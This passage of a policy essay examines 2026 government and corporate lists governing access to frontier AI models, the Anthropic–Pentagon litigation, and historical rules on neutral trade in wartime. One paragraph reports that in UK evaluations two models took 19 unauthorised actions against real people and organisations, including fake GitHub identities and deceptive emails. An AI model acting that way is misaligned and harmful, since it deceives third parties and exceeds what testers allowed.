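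The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or pre-clearance for new models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the Anthropic letter was a "stark contradiction" of this promise. The letter does conflict with the spirit of the order, but the order's wording is too narrow to support this argument. It limits only what officials may do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including Commerce's export controls.

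### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The government first tested this approach before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

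OpenAI opened the preview the next day. About 20 partners received the models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*, which cited Bloomberg. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. Axios wrote of "government-approved partners", but OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sharing a list with officials gives them a chance to object but does not require their approval. The announcement did not name the partners or explain how OpenAI had picked them.

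OpenAI does publish its own test, the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model and gave this as one reason for a phased release, so some of the caution was its own choice. It objected to the government's role, writing that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

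The restriction lasted 13 days. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, examined the models while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) then reported that the administration had given a "green light", and OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. But a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. OpenAI, however, said in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) that it had received a green light from government leaders, and its chief executive described weeks of "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury secretary.

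The official was right that no statute required OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI did wait. A source told Axios in June that Lutnick had wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Because the wait was formally voluntary, OpenAI's customers had no government order to challenge as unlawful, as Anthropic's customers did. They had only a company's decision about whom to serve, which companies are usually free to make.

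### The dispute over the White House list

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which AI companies, cybersecurity firms and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find and fix software flaws. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials would not name the participating companies and described them only as open-source software partners and "American critical infrastructure companies".

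CNBC then reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that Gold Eagle would also decide which organisations could have early access to new models. According to Quartz, which relayed the report, Anthropic and OpenAI would need the US government's approval for each partner. The companies could then no longer have run their own partner programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, independently. A White House official again replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies deal with it voluntarily.

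The public documents support the official's account, at least on what Gold Eagle is. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the clearinghouse carries out a different section of the June order and leaves the framework for frontier models unchanged. Quartz's article is also unreliable on a related point, because it describes Fable 5 as still restricted about two weeks after Anthropic had begun restoring it. But the CNBC report may have described the practice correctly even if it named the wrong body. The June order already gave officials a part in choosing partners, and the GPT-5.6 preview had shown how large that part could be.

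Companies still wanted to be on the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, but did not release it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for covered models. It does not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, so officials chose to keep it secret. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

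The public knows the contents of Trump's AI framework only through people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either term. Companies would submit models that were nearly ready for release, and officials from several agencies would review them together. The models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that voluntarily submitted a model could lose the use of it for a month.

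*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open-weight models are exempt, citing three people familiar with the policy who spoke separately. A practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it. But an American company could still have submitted an open model before publishing the weights, and Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they were allowed to. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models with what looked like a government seal of approval.

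The exemption also leaves out the strongest Chinese models. A voluntary scheme could have done little about them anyway. As a source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and Moonshot has little to gain from that.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged to have reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went first to organisations in the company's Daybreak programme, with paying customers to follow within days, and that OpenAI would keep the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The threshold was public and OpenAI said which abilities it was holding back, but the company still decided who counted as a trusted tester.

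By the end of that month the White House had moved towards leaving more to the companies. On 29 September, six of them signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations of their models. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists steps including an external auditor by the end of the year and a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027. None of the listed steps concerns who gets early access to a model or who decides on that access.

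### Lists of states

Access lists can also include or exclude governments. At their summit in Evian, France, in June 2026, days after the Anthropic letter, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced AI. The scheme's value depended on the US government, since the models were American. Seven weeks later, Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner under the August framework. Allies that had attended the summit did not yet have trusted status and could not tell what else they needed to do to get it.

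Britain's experience was more awkward because it lost access it already had. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped test Fable 5 before launch. The US government later asked American laboratories not to give the institute models before release, and reportedly reversed the request in October. As with GPT-5.6, this was a request to the companies, so Britain had no formal decision to appeal. It could complain to Washington or ask the laboratories to disregard the request.

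The exclusion also had drawbacks for people outside Britain. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by two American models against real people and organisations, Nolan reports. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, and about 100 organisations were already allowed to use it at the time. Testers who receive a model only after release can find such behaviour, but too late to affect the decision to release it.

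For chips, the United States tried combining trust in states with trust in particular buyers. In July 2026 a new rule upgraded the United Arab Emirates in the American export control system, but officials continued to approve advanced chips for each buyer separately. An Emirati company therefore benefited from its government's standing but still needed its own approval for the most powerful processors. This is sensible because the government in Abu Dhabi can promise that chips will not reach China, but the company that holds the chips decides who rents them. Washington also gets to decide on each new buyer, which makes the upgrade less useful to a state that wants to plan its own data centres.

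This scheme has better procedures than the lists of model partners. It rests on a published rule, and Commerce's regulations let a person directly harmed by a licensing decision appeal to the department that made it. The trusted partners of the June order have no such appeal.

Pax Silica, the broadest of these groups, is a US-led coalition for securing the supply of critical minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that the European Union and several European governments joined in late June, in the same weeks that Washington was restricting their access to the newest models. It concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases". For *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted the coalition. A representative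 replied that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies are compatible. The reply addressed American interests but not the Europeans' question of what they would receive in return for joining.

The group issued its San Francisco Declaration in November 2026. Such declarations are normally political commitments, so membership lets a government take part in discussions and perhaps earns it goodwill, but gives it no legal claim to chips or models. China objected to closed groupings. It has an obvious interest in doing so, since groups like this one aim to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies. It also runs its own licensing system for rare earth exports. Its objection still has some force for countries on neither side, because a coalition that organises the supply of chips and minerals among its members will affect prices and availability for everyone else.

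### Arguments for and against lists

The first argument for lists is speed, because a list lets some people use a model while officials are still arguing about whether everyone should. Anthropic needed almost three weeks to restore public access to Fable 5, while the organisations on Commerce's list had Mythos 5 after two. OpenAI's 20 partners received GPT-5.6 on the day the company had planned to launch it. But a list is fast only compared with a complete ban. Nobody would have needed a list if the models had been safe to release, so the argument depends on the restriction having been justified.

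The security argument is stronger. In April 2026 Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Anthropic's model, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware. If the organisations that maintain this software get such a model first, they can repair the flaws before attackers have it. Everybody who uses the software benefits, including people who are not on the list. A hospital in Lyon is safer when the maintainers of its operating system have early access, but it gains nothing when an electricity company in Ohio uses the model to protect only itself. This is a good reason to put software maintainers first and to be more sceptical of other claims to membership.

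OpenAI replied that a list also keeps defenders out, since most people who protect computer systems work for organisations that are not on it. Thirteen days of exclusion did little harm to most of them, but a year would do a great deal. The advantage to those on the list also shrinks as other models catch up. In July, Quartz reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was close to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and ahead of them on at least one independent benchmark. Giving defenders a head start is therefore a reason for a short-lived list with a fixed end date, which the June order does not require.

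Supporters can also argue that lists reward good behaviour. A data centre operator that would lose its place if chips went missing has a reason to guard them, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule offered larger allowances to buyers that met its security conditions. This works only if companies know the conditions, and a company that wants to be a trusted partner under the August framework cannot tell whether better security or lobbying in Washington would help it more.

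There are legitimate reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could adjust a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worried the agency most. Publishing the names of partners would show hackers which companies had a powerful model worth stealing. But officials could publish the criteria for partners, the number admitted and the procedure for applying without revealing any of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules for AI, argued in a post on X, quoted by Nolan, that a rulebook meant to protect the public "doesn't work" if only the technology companies know what is in it.

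Secrecy makes it hard to rule out favouritism. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned when Trump signed the order that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Nobody has produced evidence of such favouritism, but an excluded company could not tell a fair list from a partisan one, and neither could a court or a member of Congress without access to the reasons for the choices.

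The Center accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight under a civilian agency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, objects to the "de facto licensing regime" itself and expects it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Publishing the criteria would address much of the Center's complaint but little of Thierer's.

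For other countries, the main objection is that lists push allies towards suppliers that will not exclude them. The exemption for open-weight models makes switching easier, since a European ministry can download a Chinese model while it waits for permission to use an American one. But the closures of June and July were short, and Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the best American systems. Few governments would rebuild their services over a delay of two or three weeks, though they must plan for the next restriction without knowing how long it will last or whether they will be on the list. The Europeans joined Pax Silica at the worst moment of the dispute, which suggests that, at least for now, they would rather press for a place on American lists than do without American technology.

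## Companies that set access rules for governments and armies

A government was behind the partner lists of mid-2026, even when officials denied approving anything. Companies write most access rules for their own customers, without a government behind them. Armies and ministries now rent computing and AI models too, so they can be subject to a supplier's rules.

### How a private rule binds

A customer who opens an account with a provider accepts a contract, which normally includes a usage policy listing prohibited uses, such as writing malware. The customer must follow the policy because they agreed to it, and the usual penalty for breaking it is losing the account. Providers can generally change the policy without asking anyone. OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons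 in February 2025.

Providers also decide which customers to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list includes China or Russia. To enforce its list, a company can check a customer's internet address, phone number and payment card, or ask for identity and ownership documents. These checks are imperfect, since an office in Shanghai can connect through a server in Japan and pay with a foreign card.

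A provider can enforce its rules through technical measures that don't depend on the customer's cooperation, such as closing an account, switching off service in a region, running classifiers that block certain requests, or training the model to refuse them. A contract clause only records the customer's promise, but it may be all a provider has when the customer runs the model where the provider cannot see it, as armies do with classified work.

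A company's usage policy binds only those who agreed to it, unlike a statute, which binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction. Companies publish their general policies but negotiate government versions in private, and the public learned the details of the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic mainly because the two went to court. These arrangements are weakest on appeals. A customer can fill in the company's complaint form or sue for breach of contract, but the contract usually gives the company wide discretion to suspend service. Anyone the company never accepted as a customer has no contract to sue under.

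### Lines drawn by Anthropic, Microsoft and SpaceX

In September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve. Until then, firms controlled from China could use its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that such firms could use its models to help China's military or to train rival models. Later that month BIS adopted a similar ownership rule for its blacklists but soon suspended it, while Anthropic kept its own. Anthropic's rule is public and easy to understand, but it depends only on who owns a firm. The announcement offered no way for a harmless firm, such as a games studio in Singapore with a Chinese parent, to seek an exception.

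On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme that gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. No law required Anthropic to hold the model back or specified whom it should admit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic did consult the government, briefing senior officials before any outsider had the model and later admitting government partners. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency was soon using the model. All this happened within weeks of the Pentagon labelling the company a security risk.

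In 2025 Microsoft restricted an existing customer's access to its services. That August, the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records, such as accounts and emails, and said it had not looked at the customer's data. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

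Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own systems. It learned how one customer was using its cloud only through journalists' reporting. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so the cut-off may have done little more than force the unit to find another host.

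The Starlink case is older and does not concern AI, but it shows a company's rule affecting a wartime operation. SpaceX's satellite internet service had become vital to Ukraine's army after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Ukrainian naval drones that relied on Starlink lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, published a year later, gave the impression that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea because he feared nuclear escalation. Musk replied that there had been no coverage to switch off, and that he had refused Ukraine's emergency request to extend it because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson then corrected his account to match Musk's.

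Musk also said that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have switched it on if the president had told him to. If so, SpaceX was partly applying US law when it refused. In 2025, people familiar with the events told reporters that Musk had ordered existing service shut off elsewhere, during a Ukrainian offensive in the same autumn as the Crimea refusal. SpaceX called that account inaccurate. Nobody disputes that Ukrainian commanders had planned an attack without knowing about the coverage boundary. In June 2023 the Pentagon said that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but it did not disclose the terms.

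### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned limits that the Pentagon had known about and accepted. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, used versions made for national security work. Their usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic could not enforce either ban technically, because it could not see the department's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. For two years the department raised no security concern about these limits. It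 gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. Anthropic's engineers are well placed to warn about the reliability of its product, but the surveillance argument is an opinion about what the law should forbid, on which Anthropic has no more authority than anyone else. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier.

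Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms or be labelled a supply-chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

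President Trump responded the next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, with a social media post ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal decision followed on 3 March, under two statutes. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the department's letter covered only the use of Claude in work for the department, far less than Hegseth's post had. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

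### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each statute. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. She also held that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Lin stressed that the department could still choose any supplier it liked.

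In March the government warned that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After evidence showed that the company could not reach deployed models, the government argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would fail to catch tampering.

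The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, he accepted that Anthropic had acted with "noble intentions" but thought motive did not matter under this law. He also found it reasonable to fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

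Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She would have read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and warned that the majority's reading lets the government penalise any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could now count as a supply-chain risk.

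Both rulings can stand because the statutes differ, but the judges disagreed about the facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two pieces of evidence that satisfied the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had looked at what appear to be the same episodes. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. In the other episode, an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, which RedState identifies from the court papers as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop it,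 and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection.

Katsas and Lin also disagreed about motive. In the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the department acted only after the company refused the contract term. Lin answered the same argument from the government by noting that the two bans had also existed for years without penalty. Both are right, but timing cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic's final refusal was itself a public statement. Two other points favour Lin. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the label, and protecting military systems cannot explain why a contractor should be unable to use Claude in its payroll office. The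 second point carried less weight in Washington, where the court was judging Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts and make contractors stop using it for that work. Lin's permanent injunction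 still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### Whether an owner may refuse any customer

These rulings settle what the government may do to a supplier that refuses it, but not whether the supplier should be allowed to refuse. The usual argument for allowing refusal is that a company that owns a model or data centre may decide who uses it and has no general duty to sell to anyone. If the company may refuse a customer outright, it may also sell on conditions, because a customer who rejects them is no worse off than if the company had refused to sell. An army buying software is a customer, so on this argument a company may refuse it or serve it only for some purposes.

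Few people dispute the premise about ownership. The freedom not to sell has exceptions, including laws against racial discrimination and the Defense Production Act, so it holds only until a legislature decides otherwise. The weakest step in the argument is from a right to refuse a sale to a right to set conditions on it. A customer that has built its work around a service can be left much worse off by a new condition than if it had never signed up, as Ukraine's drone crews found. This objection applies less to Anthropic, because its two bans were in the terms from the start and the department asked for the change. The premise that an army is a customer like any other is only partly true, because an army buys services as other customers do but belongs to a state that can change the law.

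The department's supporters argue from democratic control. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in an AFPI statement that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a president. Anthropic replied that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation. Hegseth himself said that he had many other suppliers, and a refusal is hardly a veto if the customer can go to a competitor. Anthropic's reply would be weaker if every leading developer insisted on the same two bans, since the companies together would then be making policy for the army. Michael's testimony also weakens it. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them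 in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. If a general has to phone a supplier for an exception during an attack, a private company is in the chain of command, even if it always agrees.

An equal-access duty requires a business to serve all comers. English common law placed one on innkeepers and ferrymen, and many countries later placed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers, mostly because customers had nowhere else to go. By that test, Starlink in 2022 looks like an essential service, but Claude in 2026 does not, at least for a buyer as large as the Pentagon. Even an essential service may refuse some uses. A railway can refuse to carry explosives, but it cannot refuse a passenger because of who owns his employer. An equal-access duty would therefore threaten Anthropic's rule on who owns its customers more than its two bans on uses. Microsoft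 could defend its cut-off as consistent with equal access, since Smith said that the company applies its ban on mass surveillance of civilians in every country. That claim is hard to check while Microsoft cannot see what most of its military customers are doing.

A foreign ministry may care less about the company's principles than about who can override them. Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned firms because Beijing can compel them, and a ministry in Brasília could object to Anthropic because Washington can compel it. Washington did so in June, and Anthropic obeyed the order within hours. Anthropic does not claim to be neutral. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called it vital that AI help to protect democratic countries, including his own, and to beat "our autocratic adversaries". The company can point to a real difference from the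 Chinese-owned firms, since it sued its own government and won an injunction in 17 days, but it did not sue over the June order.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments that it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Two months later, in answer to a French senator, the company's legal director in France said under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent. The promise to sue is no guarantee either, because Microsoft would have to obey the order while the case went on unless a judge suspended the order.

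## How belligerents and neutral traders fought over the rules of wartime trade

Like Microsoft's European customers, neutral merchants in earlier wars could not count on a court to act in time, because warships seized their cargoes before courts ruled. Each belligerent wanted to keep supplies from its enemy, while neutral traders wanted to sell to both sides. Between 1780 and 1918 the two groups fought over lists of forbidden goods, shipments through third countries, advance approvals and blacklists, all of which have close counterparts in today's rules on AI.

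### What a warship could stop

The law of naval war gave belligerents two main reasons to interfere with neutral trade. One was contraband, meaning goods useful in war on their way to the enemy. A belligerent could seize weapons and other goods made for war, called absolute contraband, if they were going anywhere in enemy territory. It could seize goods with both military and civilian uses, called conditional contraband, only if they were going to the enemy's government or armed forces. It could not seize other goods as contraband. If a Dutch ship sailed for Bremen with rifles, flour and paper, a British captain could take the rifles, could take the flour only with evidence that it was going to the German government or armed forces, and had to leave the paper.

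The other reason was blockade, which closes an enemy coast to all ships and would have stopped the paper too. A blockade was lawful only if warships actually prevented access to the coast and if it applied equally to ships of every nation.

Belligerents used visit and search to enforce both. A warship stopped a merchant ship, and an officer went aboard to read its papers and question the crew. If he found good reason to suspect the ship, he sent it to port, where a prize court decided whether the captor could keep the ship or its cargo. The court belonged to the captor's own country, although it was supposed to apply international law. Tucker, in *The Law of War and Neutrality at Sea*, a study for the US Naval War College, writes that British and American courts at first considered only evidence from the ship itself, so the captor had to justify the seizure with whatever was on board.

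### Two leagues and a treaty

In the 1770s Britain claimed the right to take enemy goods off neutral ships, and it often treated timber and hemp for shipbuilding as contraband. This hurt the Baltic states, which sold both to the French navy. On 31 December 1779 a British squadron insisted on searching a Dutch convoy in the Channel, exchanged fire with its naval escort and took the merchant ships to Portsmouth.

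Ten weeks later Catherine II of Russia sent the belligerents five principles:

- Neutral ships may sail freely between the ports of countries at war and along their coasts.
- Enemy goods on a neutral ship are safe, except for contraband.
- Contraband means only the arms and military supplies listed in Russia's 1766 trade treaty with Britain, which left out timber and hemp.
- A port is under blockade only if warships are close enough to make entering it dangerous.
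- Prize courts should judge cases by these rules.

Denmark-Norway and Sweden joined Russia that summer in the League of Armed Neutrality and agreed to protect their merchants with warships. Several other states followed. Kulsrud, a historian of neutrality at sea, argues that some neutral states of the period used "militant neutrality" to profit from the belligerents' difficulties. Russia's contraband list did suit its exporters.

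Britain never accepted the principles, but it mostly left the league's ships alone because it was already fighting France, Spain and the American rebels and did not want to fight Russia as well. But in December 1780 it declared war on the Dutch before they had finished joining, and the league did not fight on their behalf.

Paul I of Russia revived the league in 1800 with Denmark-Norway, Sweden and Prussia. The main new dispute was over convoys. Denmark held that nobody could search merchant ships under naval escort if the escort's officer gave his word that they carried no contraband. Britain disagreed, and this time it could spare a fleet. It defeated the Danes at Copenhagen on 2 April 1801. Conspirators had murdered Paul the month before, and his successor reached an agreement with Britain in June. Russia gave up the protection of enemy goods on neutral ships and allowed warships to search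 convoys, while Britain accepted a contraband list without shipbuilding materials. Russia therefore got part of what the league had wanted, despite the defeat at Copenhagen.

The main principle of 1780 became law after the Crimean War. Britain and France, allies in that war, had different rules on neutral trade, and each had suspended the harsher parts of its own. In 1856 the peace conference made this compromise permanent in the Declaration of Paris, formally the *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*. The declaration bans privateering, the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant ships. Except for contraband, it protects enemy goods on neutral ships and neutral goods on enemy ships. It also requires a blockade to be effective to be binding. The declaration binds only the states that join it, and the United States, which had a small navy and relied on privateers, did not join.

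None of the four rules defined contraband, so belligerents could still take more neutral goods by declaring more things contraband.

### Goods that stopped on the way

In the American Civil War, the Union blockaded the Confederate coast. British merchants shipped goods to the neutral port of Nassau in the Bahamas, where fast steamers picked them up and carried them through the blockade. If only the first leg of the journey counted in law, the Union could not lawfully seize a cargo until it left Nassau.

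American courts looked at a cargo's whole journey, an approach known as the doctrine of continuous voyage. In the cases of the ships *Bermuda* and *Springbok*, the Supreme Court upheld the navy's capture of goods on their way to Nassau because it concluded that their real destination was the Confederacy. The *Peterhoff* was sailing for Matamoros, a Mexican port across the river from Texas. The Court held that trade through Mexico did not break the blockade, but it let the captors keep the army boots and artillery harness on board because they were contraband meant for Confederate forces.

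According to Tucker, most legal writers and governments condemned the decisions, but Britain did not protest, even though its traders had lost the most. As a naval power that expected to fight again, Britain had reason to want the precedent. In 1900, during the Boer War, it used the doctrine against German merchant ships, and Germany protested.

The leading naval powers tried to settle these rules in the Declaration of London, the *Declaration concerning the Laws of Naval War* (1909). It listed absolute and conditional contraband, and a belligerent could add to either list by notifying other states. It also listed goods that no belligerent could declare contraband, including raw cotton, rubber, metal ores and paper. The doctrine of continuous voyage would apply to absolute contraband but generally not to conditional contraband. A belligerent could therefore seize rifles bound for Germany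 through Rotterdam, but not flour shipped the same way.

The declaration was meant to supply the law for an international prize court, which would have heard appeals from belligerents' own courts. The House of Lords rejected the British bill to carry out the plan in 1911. No state ratified the declaration, and the court never opened.

### Britain's wartime system and the American protests

When war broke out in 1914, the United States asked the belligerents to follow the Declaration of London anyway. Britain agreed, but with changes. In October 1914 the United States gave up its request and fell back on the older customary law, which was vaguer and so easier for Britain to reinterpret. Britain kept changing the declaration's rules until it dropped them in July 1916.

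Britain first expanded the contraband lists, moving goods from the free list to conditional contraband and then to absolute contraband, arguing that modern war used nearly everything. In April 1916 it openly stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of contraband, because so many German civilians worked for the war and the German government controlled imports so tightly. Germany did much the same by treating almost every large British port as a military base, so it could presume that food shipped there was for the armed forces.

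Tucker finds this reasoning flawed because, although some part of almost any import will reach an army, that was also true in earlier wars and doesn't show that any particular shipment will. The British case was strongest for cotton, which Britain declared contraband in August 1915. By then Germany had forbidden its textile factories to use cotton without military permission, except in very special cases. Britain kept cotton on the contraband list but agreed to buy enough to hold up the price, because the American South depended on cotton exports.

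Britain also set quotas for neutral countries. If a country imported much more of something than it had before the war, Britain presumed that the surplus was for Germany. *The British Ambassador (Spring Rice) to the Secretary of State*, sent in Washington in April 1916, sets out the British government's defence of this system. Sweden had imported an average of 888 tons of lard a year before the war and 9,318 tons in 1915, nearly all from the United States. Other consignments of meat products were addressed to dock workers, a baker and a maker of musical instruments.

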